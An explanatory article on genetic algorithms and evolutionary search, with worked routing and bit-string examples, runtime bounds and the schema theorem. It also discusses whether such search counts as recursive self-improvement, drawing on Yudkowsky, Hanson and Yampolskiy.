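# Genetic algorithms and evolutionary search: why they are a form of search, and how they differ from self-improvement

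## How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that solve problems by trial and error. A program starts with a set of possible solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, keeps the better ones and repeats the process from those, often for hundreds of rounds. The genetic algorithm is the best-known form. Engineers have used these methods routinely since the 1990s. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, list aircraft design, airline crew scheduling and vehicle routing among the applications at the time.

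In ordinary evolutionary search, only the solutions evolve. The program that produces them is the same at the end of the run as at the start, which is the usual reason for calling the method search rather than self-improvement. Because the vocabulary comes from biology, readers may think the program itself is evolving.

### One van, twenty addresses

Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits 20 addresses and returns, and the dispatcher wants the order of visits with the least driving time. Each possible order is a *candidate*, and all the orders make up the *search space*. There are 20 × 19 × … × 1 orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so a computer that checked a million a second would take about 77,000 years to check them all.

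The *fitness function* is the rule that gives a candidate its score. For the van, the score can be the driving time in minutes with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. The *evaluator* is whatever computes the score. Here it is a short program that looks up 21 driving times in a table and adds them. Other evaluators take far more work to run. *An Overview of Evolutionary Computation* (Spears, De Jong and colleagues) mentions elaborate simulations, and *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith) describes control strategies for container cranes that engineers scored on a physical crane. The score can also fail to reflect what the dispatcher wanted. If a typing error in the table makes one leg take zero minutes, the search will fill up with routes that use that leg, and their high scores won't match their real driving times.

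The candidates that the program holds at a given time, say 100 routes, are the *population*. (A population that never discards old candidates is an *archive*.) *Variation* makes new candidates from these. A *mutation* changes one route, for instance by swapping two stops. A *crossover* combines two routes, but the result may not be a valid route. Suppose the van has only six stops, and the parents are ABCDEF and CAFBED. Joining the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second gives ABCBED, which visits B twice and never reaches F. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, uses route-finding to make the point that operators such as mutation and crossover have to suit what they vary. One repair is to keep ABC from the first parent and add the missing stops in the second parent's order, which gives the valid route ABCFED.

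*Selection* is how the program chooses which candidates to keep and which to vary next. The simplest version keeps the best 100 and drops the rest. "Roulette wheel" selection gives each candidate a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to its score. This requires positive scores, so the van's would need rescaling. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. All of these methods use only the scores, as Bäck and colleagues point out, so the same selection code can work for a van and an aircraft wing.

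Spears and colleagues work through one round with car engines and made-up scores. Four engines score 50, 100, 300 and 150. The engines that scored 300 and 150 become parents and exchange some features. Both parents have four cylinders, so crossover alone can only produce four-cylinder children. A mutation then gives one child six cylinders, and that child scores 350, better than anything in the original population. Its sibling scores 250. Keeping the best four of the six engines raises the average score from 150 to 262.5.

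Seemingly minor details of selection matter. Under the roulette rule, the engine with 300 points would have had a 50% chance at each draw, since the four scores add up to 600. Adding 10,000 to every score keeps the ranking the same but lowers that engine's chance to about 25%, barely better than if one of the four were picked at random. David Fogel (1994), in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, warns that adding a large constant can cancel selection and leave a random walk.

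### The loop

Here *v* stands for variation, *f* for scoring, *s* for selection and *P* for the population.

```
P ← a random first population
repeat until the stopping rule holds:
    Q ← v(P)     (altered copies of P, often with P itself included)
    R ← f(Q)     (the same candidates, each with its score)
    P ← s(R)     (the candidates that go on to the next round)
```

Written as a single update from round *t* to round *t* + 1, this is

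$$P_{t+1} = s(f(v(P_t)))$$

The introduction to a later reprint of Fogel's paper gives an even shorter form, $x[t+1] = s(v(x[t]))$, in which *s* includes the scoring. Real algorithms start this cycle at different points. Genetic algorithms usually apply selection when they choose parents, while evolution strategies usually apply it when they choose survivors.

During a run, *P* changes, and so do *Q* and *R*, which the program recomputes from *P* each round. The rules *v*, *f* and *s* stay fixed, as do the stopping rule and the format in which the program writes down a candidate. Variation involves random draws, so the same population can produce different offspring on different occasions, but the probabilities behind the draws do not change. The program proposes different routes in round 400 than in round 1 because it starts from different routes, but it makes and judges them in the same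 way. Together, *v* and *s* can be called the *improver*, since they turn the current candidates into the next ones.

### Other ways to search

Exhaustive search scores every candidate, so it always finds the best one. At the speed assumed above, this takes under four seconds for ten addresses but is impractical for twenty. Random sampling scores randomly chosen candidates until it reaches its *evaluation budget*, the number of candidates it may generate and score. It does not use earlier scores to choose later candidates, so the thousandth route is no more likely to be good than the first.

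Hill climbing repeatedly tries a small change to a single route and keeps the change if the score improves. This works when similar candidates have similar scores, as they do here, because swapping two stops alters at most four of the 21 legs. However, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, a route that no single swap improves even though a very different route is much shorter.

Simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal, reduces that risk by sometimes accepting a worse candidate. If the present route scores $w_P$ and the new one scores less, $w_O$, the program accepts the new one with probability

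$$e^{-(w_P - w_O)/T}$$

where *T* is a "temperature" that the program lowers as the run goes on. At *T* = 10 a route five minutes longer gets in about 61% of the time, and at *T* = 1 less than 1% of the time. The search wanders early and settles late.

Evolutionary search differs from these methods in keeping a population of candidates. One bad local optimum need not trap them all, and crossover can combine useful parts from different candidates. The distinction isn't sharp, because an evolutionary algorithm that has one parent and one mutant, and keeps the better of the two, is a hill climber. Altenberg also classes simulated annealing as an evolutionary algorithm, with a single parent and a selection rule that sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

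None of these methods needs derivatives. Most classical optimisation computes its next trial from the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A delivery route has no gradient, because the order of its stops can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. The loop above uses only the score that *f* returns, which can come from a simulation or a measurement that nobody could write as a formula. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, either. Miikkulainen and Forrest, in *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (2021), contrast this approach, which needs only an overall measure of success, with deep learning from known correct answers.

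The drawback is that a score carries little information. A gradient in a thousand variables indicates how to adjust each of them, whereas a score is a single number, so the search must find out by trial which change was responsible for it. Where a good gradient exists, using it normally takes far less computation.

Evolutionary search can require many evaluations, and it is not settled how much this matters in practice. Eiben and Smith report a 2012 comparison by Pošík, Huyer and Pál on synthetic problems, in which mathematical programming methods beat evolutionary ones when few evaluations were allowed, and an evolution strategy did best when many were allowed. But they also report that in industry, evolution strategies have proved useful when evaluations are scarce. These findings may both be right, since they concern different problems.

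Evolutionary search is also limited by the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. They show that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can do better only on problems that suit it. Evolution does no better than guessing on a combination lock that gives no sign until all the digits are right, because every wrong guess gets the same score and selection can't favour one over another. Early attempts to evolve computer programs came close to this situation. Richard Friedberg's 1958 attempt frequently stagnated, and Michael Conrad later observed that a slight change to a program tends to change its behaviour radically.

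The van's route is the opposite case, because the problem has structure that a specialized method can exploit. The time of a route is the sum of the times of its legs, and a technique called dynamic programming uses that fact to find the best 20-stop route, guaranteed, in under a billion steps. An evolutionary search would probably find a good route quickly but could not prove it was the best. Eiben and Smith quote a saying from the field that an evolutionary algorithm is "the second best solver for any problem". The best solver may take people years to develop, which is often a good reason to use an evolutionary algorithm instead.

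### Three schools and a merger

Several people, including Nils Aall Barricelli and Alex Fraser, simulated evolution on computers in the 1950s. The schools of research that lasted began in the 1960s and 1970s, and they had different goals.

In the United States, Lawrence Fogel developed evolutionary programming in pursuit of artificial intelligence. He mutated finite-state machines, simple devices that turn one string of symbols into another, and kept the machines that best predicted the next symbol in a sequence. In Berlin in 1964, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel were looking for the shape of a hinged plate with the least drag, which they already knew was flat. When they adjusted one hinge at a time, they kept getting stuck at an S-shaped fold. They reached the flat plate by making small random changes to the whole shape and keeping them only if the drag fell. This method, with one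 parent and one child, became the first evolution strategy.

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted a general theory of adaptation. In his genetic algorithms, described in a 1975 book, he represented candidates as strings of bits. He treated crossover as the main source of novelty and mutation as secondary, at a rate of perhaps one bit in a thousand. Fogel's school relied on mutation and used no crossover.

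According to Bäck and colleagues, the schools had little contact until their members began meeting at conferences in the early 1990s. The common name, evolutionary computation, dates from 1991, and a journal of that name followed in 1993. Bäck, Kononova and colleagues (2023) call this the field's "big unification" in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization*. Altenberg dates the unification to the mid-1990s and counts a fourth school, John Koza's genetic programming, which had grown out of Holland's. The schools could merge because they had all been running the same loop.

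### Where the likeness to biology stops

In population genetics, fitness means the expected number of offspring, which nobody assigns. In evolutionary computation, it means the score, and a programmer chooses the scoring rule before the run starts. The inputs to the standard algorithm in Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Genetic Algorithms* include the fitness function and a threshold score at which the run ends. The dispatcher can decide that a six-hour route is good enough and stop the run, or change the goal to least fuel and start over. The population cannot die out, because the program refills it every round.

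Miikkulainen and Forrest note that computer versions of evolution use smaller populations and stronger selection than are found in nature, so they discard neutral or slightly harmful changes that natural populations keep and sometimes build on later. They also find no computer run that made a major transition, like the one from single cells to many-celled bodies, unless people engineered the step.

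Genetic algorithms differ from biological evolution in one way that bears directly on self-improvement. In living things, the molecules that copy DNA, and occasionally make errors, are themselves products of genes, so selection can act on the machinery that produces variation as well as on the body. In the standard program, as Altenberg describes it, the code for scoring, variation and selection is entirely separate from the data that represent the candidates. Even a very good route therefore cannot change the code that swaps its stops.

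That separation is a design choice, and designers have blurred it since at least 1967, when Jon Reed, Robert Toombs and Barricelli let candidates carry their own mutation and crossover rates, so that these rates evolved too. Once designers let parts of the search program evolve, the label "evolutionary" is no longer enough to tell which parts of a system its own results can change, and each system has to be checked individually.

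## The argument that a fixed core makes it search and not self-improvement

The usual argument that evolutionary search is not self-improvement starts from this separation between the search program and its candidates. In steps, it goes like this:

1. No result of the run can change the evaluator, the variation or the selection. They belong to the program's *fixed core*, meaning the parts of a system that no result of its own run can change.
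2. The candidates are products. The program copies, alters and scores them, but no candidate ever runs the search.
3. A search gets better at searching only if something that does the searching changes.
4. So the search is no better at searching when it ends than when it began.
5. A process that gets no better at searching is search and not self-improvement.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the program, and anyone can check them by reading the code. Step 3 is close to a definition, though being "better at searching" has to be distinguished from finding better routes. The van program makes shorter routes late in a run only because it starts from better ones. If the dispatcher gives it a new city and a new random population, it will do no better or worse than it would have without the first run. Step 5 depends on what "self-improvement" means, and people who agree about everything else can disagree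 about that.

### Yudkowsky's protected interpreter

One main source of the argument is a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky separates what an optimizing process produces (the object level, such as cats and butterflies) from the structure of the process itself (the meta level, such as mutation, recombination and reproduction). Gene pools build on their earlier results, since each adaptation opens the way to others. But Yudkowsky says they can do this only because natural selection runs in the background as a "protected interpreter" that the evolution of species does not rewrite. He compares evolution to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs".

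Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, which are inventions that changed how evolution works. Cells and DNA separated stored information from moving machinery, and sex let selection try genes in new combinations. Yudkowsky thinks a good programmer would come up with such ideas in ten minutes, yet they were so rare and so powerful that biologists divide the history of life by them. He describes human thought in the same way. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers.

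Yudkowsky was writing about nature and future AI, but his argument fits a standard genetic algorithm better than it fits nature, because the van program allows no such exceptions.

Yudkowsky also warns that accelerating results do not show that whatever produces them has improved. In his account, the optimizing pressure within each epoch of history stayed roughly constant while the products improved at an accelerating rate, because one object-level invention led to the next.

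### Part of the dispute is over a word

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts self-changing software into three classes in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015). Self-modification changes code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement makes software do its job better, and Yampolskiy's examples include genetic algorithms. In recursive self-improvement, each new version is also better at optimizing the versions after it, and the system can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one several times. Engineering a faster type of memory would count as recursive, but adding more memory would not. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a longer treatment, defines a recursively self-improving system as one that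 "gets better at getting better".

Yampolskiy says that a genetic algorithm is self-improving and a defender of the five-step argument says that it is not, but they can still agree about everything the program does. Yampolskiy keeps genetic algorithms out of the recursive class because a run may improve performance but is unlikely to make the overall algorithm fundamentally more capable. Yudkowsky would exclude them for much the same reason.

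Whether the van program improves itself depends on what "self" includes. If it includes the population of routes, the program changes itself during a run and does its task better as a result, which is self-improvement in the weak sense. If it includes only the search code, the program has not changed at all. The term "self-improvement" also fits more naturally when the candidates are the program's own settings than when they are delivery routes or aircraft wings.

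Even in the recursive case, the meaning of "self" is unclear. Yampolskiy asks what it refers to if most of the source code changes from one generation to the next, and suggests the term "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the problem. The question was still open in November 2026, when Salvaggio put it to the AI industry in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Recent surveys differ on what "self-improvement" means. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which covers 1,250 papers, notes that researchers apply the term to models that revise a single answer, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised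 system afterwards, including for further improvement. A genetic algorithm nearly meets that definition if its population counts as part of the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, requires a revision of the improver itself and calls other lasting changes "self-evolution", so a genetic algorithm clearly does not meet its definition.

The stricter usage is also the older one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, where recursive self-improvement means an increase in a system's capacity to improve rather than in its performance on a task. Under this definition, the five-step argument makes a substantial claim about evolutionary search that does not depend on where one draws the boundary of the self.

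### A fixed evaluator or a fixed improver

The argument is that three things are fixed, but people often mention only one. Some say evolutionary search is not self-improvement because the evaluator is fixed, since a human chose the goal and the program cannot change it. Others say the reason is that the improver, which is variation and selection together, is fixed. These are different arguments, and the one about the evaluator fails.

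A fixed goal can't be the reason evolutionary search doesn't count as self-improvement, because an agent with a fixed goal can still improve itself. For example, a chess-playing agent might be able to rewrite all of its own code, including the part that proposes rewrites, while its evaluator remains a fixed test that counts its wins against a fixed set of opponents. It might find one useful rewrite in the first month and, a year later, after several changes to the part that looks for rewrites, find one a day. This would be a clear case of recursive self-improvement, even though the agent's goal never changed.

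Conversely, a program can change its evaluator without getting better at searching. The dispatcher's program could switch its scoring rule every hundred rounds, from driving time to fuel to distance, while swapping stops and keeping the best routes exactly as before.

An evaluator guides a search as well as defining its goal, which complicates the argument. A four-digit combination lock that gives no sign of progress can take 10,000 tries to open. If the score counted the correct digits, trying each digit in turn would open the lock in 40 tries at most. A run that could reshape its own evaluator in this way, or make it faster to compute, might search much better even with the same variation and selection. Strictly, then, step 4 requires a fixed improver and an evaluator that the run cannot turn into a better guide. The argument depends mostly on the improver being fixed, and does not depend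 on the goal being fixed. Standard evolutionary search meets both of step 4's conditions.

There are good reasons to keep the goal fixed in a system that changes everything else. Yampolskiy asks whether self-improving software must carry some parts unchanged from generation to generation, such as its goals or the module that verifies new versions. He compares these parts to stretches of DNA that related species share, and points out that people will want later versions to work on the same problem as the first. A fixed goal also makes progress easier to measure. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a study of how researchers test claims of recursive self-improvement, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out that once a system changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Scores could rise just because the judge had become more lenient.

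### Every program has some fixed level

The obvious objection is that this argument would rule out self-improvement in any system. The chess agent may rewrite all of its code, but an interpreter still has to run that code, the interpreter needs a processor, and the processor obeys the laws of physics. If any fixed level is enough to disqualify a system, the argument doesn't distinguish genetic algorithms from anything else.

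Yudkowsky anticipated this. He writes that an AI that rewrote itself down to the machine code would still have a protected level "of a sort", but that level would do none of the optimizing, and all the structure that did would be open to change. Natural selection and the human brain are different because they are protected and also do the optimizing.

One way to apply this reply is to replace a fixed part and see how the search changes. With a different but correct interpreter and the same random numbers, the van program will propose the same routes. With a selection rule that picks routes by coin toss, the search becomes a random walk. The selection rule is therefore part of what makes the program a search, while the interpreter only carries the search out. "Fixed core" is too broad a term for the argument as people often state it, because the only fixed machinery that matters is what decides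 what to try next and what to keep.

By this test, a frozen language model that writes the variations is a fixed level that does a good deal of optimizing, since a weaker model would propose worse changes. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, has no such level, because it may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Most systems built so far fall between these two, so it is more useful to ask how much of the optimizing is done by parts the system cannot change than whether it has any such parts.

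Computability theory does support the objection in one respect. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, writes *A* for the outside information that an agent can consult, such as a database, and defines

$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \{D : D \leq_T A\}$$

$\mathcal{C}(A)$ is the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program could solve with access to *A*, given unlimited time and memory. Lu considers an agent that can rewrite its solver, evaluator and improver as often as it likes. He proves that if a program with access to *A* can carry out every step of the rewriting, and the process always ends with a correct answer, then the problem the agent solves was already in $\mathcal{C}(A)$.

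A single unchanging program can store the solver, evaluator and improver as data, carry out each rewrite in turn, and report the final answer. So whatever the self-rewriting agent can decide, some fixed program can decide too. Self-revision therefore can't enable an agent to solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Access to new outside information, unlike rewriting alone, can enlarge the set of solvable problems.

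This does not prove that self-improvement is only search, because $\mathcal{C}(A)$ takes no account of time. Exhaustive search can already find the van's best route in principle, but it would take 77,000 years. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores the answers it has worked out in a growing table, and so can keep getting faster on more inputs forever without leaving the class of problems it started in. Lu says that the theorem sets no limit on practical gains and cannot show that future ones will be small. If recursive self-improvement matters, it is because it changes how long it takes to find things.

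### A toy comparison

Suppose a searcher succeeds on 1% of its tries, where a success is an improvement worth keeping. Each improvement then takes 100 tries on average, so 50 improvements take about 5,000. A second searcher also starts at 1%, but each success multiplies its success rate by 1.1. Its first improvement takes 100 tries on average, its second about 91, its third about 83, and the total for 50 is

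$$\sum_{k=0}^{49} \frac{100}{1.1^k} \approx 1{,}090$$

The advantage is small at first. After ten improvements, the improving searcher has used about 676 tries and the fixed one 1,000. But the last ten improvements take the improving searcher about 15 tries, while the fixed one needs another 1,000. By then the toy model is close to its limit, because the success rate is 97% before the 49th improvement and cannot exceed 100%.

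The rise of a tenth per success is pure assumption. It resembles the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, discussed by Yampolskiy, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. The thesis could fail because improvements to the searcher run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is run on its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The task could also get harder as the easy improvements run out. The table shows how much the results depend on these assumptions.

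| Assumption | Average tries for 50 improvements |
|---|---|
| The success rate stays at 1% | 5,000 |
| Each success raises the rate by a tenth | about 1,090 |
| The first success raises the rate by 20%, the second by 3%, later ones not at all | about 4,070 |
| The searcher stays the same, and each improvement takes a tenth more tries to find than the last | about 116,000 |
| Each success makes the searcher a tenth better, and the next improvement a tenth harder to find | 5,000 |

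With gains like those in Yampolskiy's example, self-improvement saves less than a fifth of the tries. On the task that gets harder, it cuts the total from 116,000 to 5,000, even though progress never speeds up.

The toy model also leaves out the tries spent working out how to improve the searcher. In the model, every success at the task improves the searcher too, whereas in the van program a shorter route leaves the search code unchanged. Evolution strategies that adjust their own mutations come a little closer to the model. A change to a searcher can also make it worse. If each success lowered the success rate by a tenth, 50 improvements would take about 174,000 tries.

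Yudkowsky considers whether each equal step of improvement might require exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answers that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on the line that led to humans, and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. But this evidence comes from a single lineage, and nobody has a scale for measuring whether its steps were equal. Yudkowsky himself calls the reasoning analogical and good at best for qualitative predictions.

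### Hanson's criticism

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in June 2008 with *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. Hanson read Yudkowsky as ranking the causes of growth. In this ranking, new optimizing processes, such as natural selection or human culture, matter most. Changes to how those processes work, such as sex, writing and science, come next, and object-level inventions matter least. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky gave no theoretical argument for this order, and he then tested it against history.

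Hanson used a list of five major events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, then thread-like bacteria, single cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and, 0.6 billion years ago, animals. He counted perhaps two of these as changes to how evolution works, and none as the start of a new optimizing process. This is weak evidence, as he partly admitted. A record that begins with cells could hardly show the start of natural selection as a separate event.

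Hanson's evidence from human history is better. He says the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have raised them far more than the other two. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but probably didn't cause it, since few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers. Hanson thinks people simply accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. He guesses that industry came mainly from the growth of networks of specialists, and not from scientific thinking, which had come and gone many times before.

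If that is right, object-level progress can matter as much as a change to the process that produces it. The farming case also shows that the two are hard to separate, since farming fed many more people, some of whom invented things.

Hanson's later posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), add a case in which people deliberately tried to improve the improver. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. The team produced the computer mouse and an early hypertext system, and gave a famous demonstration of them in 1968. By the mid-1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The team's tools did feed back into its work, but the returns were modest. Hanson thought the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, because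 good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the team was too slow in turning its output back into input.

None of this undermines the argument about genetic algorithms. Hanson accepts that one can sort innovations by level and that the more "meta" ones are probably stronger, other things being equal, but he denies that they dominate. His most useful point for judging later systems is that the ability to change one's own meta level "need not give such systems anything like the wisdom" to change it well. A search whose fixed core has been removed may therefore still get no better at searching.

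### Telling a better improver from a better product

This makes it necessary to measure whether an improver has improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement." *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly concludes that a process can produce stronger agents without improving the mechanism that produces them.

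Chen and colleagues write that a fixed improver can produce a better final system, accumulate gains from round to round, and do so in a repeatable run. They add that many useful systems are of this kind. The van program does all three.

Some apparent gains are only noise. Suppose a system's evaluator is noisy, and a loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current version. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the loop tries 99 proposals, none of them really better or worse than the original, it will still accept about four on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, the reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations. Tests that played no part in the selection would show no gain on average.

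Even accurate scores can't show whether the improver got better. In the toy comparison, a log of 50 improvements found about 100 tries apart could come from a fixed searcher on a task of constant difficulty, or from an improving searcher on a task that keeps getting harder. A fixed improver can also appear to get better. Chen and colleagues imagine two starting systems that both score zero, where any improver would gain 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. If a run reaches the easier one later, its improver will seem to have become eight times as good. They prove that when each state of the system always comes with the same improver, no number of further runs can show whether the improver got better or the system became easier to improve.

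Their remedy is a *swap test*. The researcher gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. The test is informative only for systems that can change their improver. In a standard genetic algorithm, the earlier and later improvers are the same code, so the result is known in advance.

Other proposals use slightly different criteria. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires that a system be able to make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than the system that produced it, or a larger improvement with the same resources. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has separate tests for whether a robot acts better, whether a new procedure trains better, and whether an improved improver is better at improving itself.

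Researchers seldom run the swap test. Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and examined the 114 that ran and tested an improvement loop. The search misses much related work, as it found only two of 20 representative works from another survey. Among the 90 studies that described their own system as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed a better improver. Of those, 23 reported some related comparison, often between a run that could change its improver and one that could not. Such a comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It does not show that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because the two runs usually pass through different systems along the way. Only four of the 26 compared the earlier and later improvers from the same starting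 point with the same budget.

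## A genetic algorithm on a string of bits, compared with simpler searches

A genetic algorithm is easiest to follow on strings of zeros and ones, scored by the number of ones. Researchers call this scoring rule OneMax. The best string is known in advance to be all ones, so people can calculate how long a search takes to reach it.

### One generation by hand

Take a population of four random strings of eight bits.

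| Parent | String | Score | Chance at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10110100 | 4 | 25% |
| B | 01100110 | 4 | 25% |
| C | 11101011 | 6 | 37.5% |
| D | 00010001 | 2 | 12.5% |

The scores add up to 16, so under the roulette rule each string's chance is its score divided by 16. Suppose the first two draws pick C and A. *Single-point crossover* cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the pieces after the cut. With a cut after bit 4, the children are:

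- 1110 from C and 0100 from A, giving 11100100, which scores 4
- 1011 from A and 1011 from C, giving 10111011, which scores 6

A mutation then flips bit 2 of the second child, which becomes 11111011 and scores 7. Suppose the next two parents drawn are C again and B, and the cut falls after bit 2. Their children, 11100110 and 01101011, score 5 each. The four children replace the four parents, which completes one round, or *generation*. The average score has risen from 4 to 5.25.

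Crossover contributed nothing to this rise, because each pair of parents had ten ones between them and so did their children before the mutation. Selection raised the average to 5 by picking C twice and D not at all, which was lucky, since the expected average was 4.5. Mutation added the last 0.25.

Only one string in the new population, the best one, has a 1 in position 4. Its chance of being picked at each draw is now 7 in 21, so there is about a 20% chance that all four draws of the next round will miss it. Every string would then have a 0 in that position, and the 1 could return only through a chance mutation, not through crossover. Losses like this matter a great deal in larger experiments.

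### How long the simplest version takes

The running time of a full genetic algorithm is hard to calculate, so theorists often start with a version that has one parent, one child and no crossover, called the (1+1) EA (evolutionary algorithm). As Lehre and Oliveto (2017) define it in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, the program starts with a random string of *n* bits. It then repeatedly makes a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as high. On average one bit flips per copy, but about 37% of copies have exactly one flipped bit, another 37% have none, and 18% have two.

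Suppose *k* zeros remain. One way to improve the string is to flip one of those zeros and leave the other *n* − 1 bits alone. The probability of this is

$$k\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}\ \ge\ \frac{k}{en}$$

because $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$ is never below 1/*e*. An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tries on average, so the score will rise within *en*/*k* evaluations on average, or sooner. The score never falls, so the program passes through each value of *k* at most once. Even if it starts from all zeros, the expected total *T* satisfies

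$$E[T]\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{en}{k}\ =\ e\,n\,H_n, \qquad H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

For 100 bits, $H_{100}$ is about 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 evaluations. Blind guessing would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a million strings a second, 1,410 evaluations would take about a millisecond, and blind guessing would take about 40 quadrillion years.

The bound is generous because a random string starts with about half its bits right, and some copies fix two zeros at once. A more exact formula, discussed in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019), gives about 1,069. The paper also gives the time for an even simpler search, which flips exactly one random bit and keeps the result if it is no worse.

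| Search on 100 bits | Average evaluations |
|---|---|
| Blind guessing | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| (1+1) EA | about 1,069 |
| Flip one random bit at a time | about 450 |
| Flip each bit once, in order, and keep each improvement | at most 101 |

The evolutionary algorithm is far better than guessing but clearly worse than two simpler methods. It wastes over a third of its evaluations on exact copies of the parent. Its advantage is that it can flip several bits at once, so it can escape a local optimum where a search that flips one bit at a time would get stuck. But escaping can be slow. If the only way out is to flip two particular bits out of 100 and nothing else, it takes about 27,000 tries on average, and with three bits, over two and a half million.

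A larger population doesn't help here, at least without crossover. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves a lower bound close to the (1+1) EA's time for every algorithm that relies on this kind of mutation.

The derivation assumes that the program doesn't change during the run, so the chance of an improvement depends only on how many zeros are left. With fifty zeros left, the next improvement takes at most about five evaluations on average, while the last one takes about 270. Progress slows even though the program works the same way throughout.

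As Hwang and Witt point out, the same times apply if the target is any hidden string and the score is the number of bits that match it, so a second run with a new target would on average take as long as the first. They add that mutation rates that change during a run usually require other methods of analysis.

### Holland's schema theorem

The (1+1) EA has no crossover, which John Holland considered the main source of novelty in a genetic algorithm. His analysis of genetic algorithms uses patterns called *schemas*. The schema 11\*\*\*\*\*\* matches every eight-bit string that starts with two ones, since a star can stand for either bit. Each eight-bit string matches 2⁸ = 256 schemas, because each position can hold either the string's own bit or a star. Scoring a few strings therefore gives some information about hundreds of schemas, an effect Holland called implicit parallelism.

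The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings in the next generation will match a given schema. In the form given in Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Genetic Algorithms*, which assumes roulette selection and single-point crossover, it is

$$E[m(s,t+1)]\ \ge\ m(s,t)\,\frac{\hat u(s,t)}{\bar f(t)}\left(1-p_c\,\frac{d(s)}{l-1}\right)(1-p_m)^{o(s)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *m*(*s*, *t*) is the number of strings in generation *t* that match schema *s*, and *E* denotes an expected value.
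- *û*(*s*, *t*) is the average score of those matching strings.
- *f̄*(*t*) is the average score of the whole population.
- *p*꜀ is the probability that a selected string undergoes crossover.
- *d*(*s*) is the distance between the first and last fixed positions in the schema, meaning those without a star.
- *l* is the length of the strings.
- *p*ₘ is the probability that mutation flips any given bit.
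- *o*(*s*) is the number of fixed positions.

The first fraction gives the effect of selection. If strings that match the schema score 50% above average, selection alone will produce 50% more of them on average. The term with *p*꜀ accounts for crossover cutting the schema apart, and the last term accounts for mutation changing one of its fixed bits.

In the population above, only C matches 11\*\*\*\*\*\*. It scores 6 and the average is 4, so the selection factor is 1.5. If *p*꜀ is 0.7 and *p*ₘ is 0.005, the crossover factor is 1 − 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.9 and the mutation factor is about 0.99. Multiplying these factors gives an expected number of matches in the next generation of at least 1.34. C is also the only string that matches 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1, which has the same number of fixed bits. But those bits are seven places apart, so any cut separates them, and the bound falls to 0.45. Short schemas with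 few fixed bits and high scores tend to spread.

This led to the *building-block hypothesis*, which holds that a genetic algorithm works well because crossover joins short, high-scoring schemas into longer and better ones. The theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis, because its formula includes crossover only as a source of loss and doesn't describe how new schemas arise. The bound also covers only one generation. As a good schema spreads, the population's average score approaches the schema's own, so the selection factor falls towards 1.

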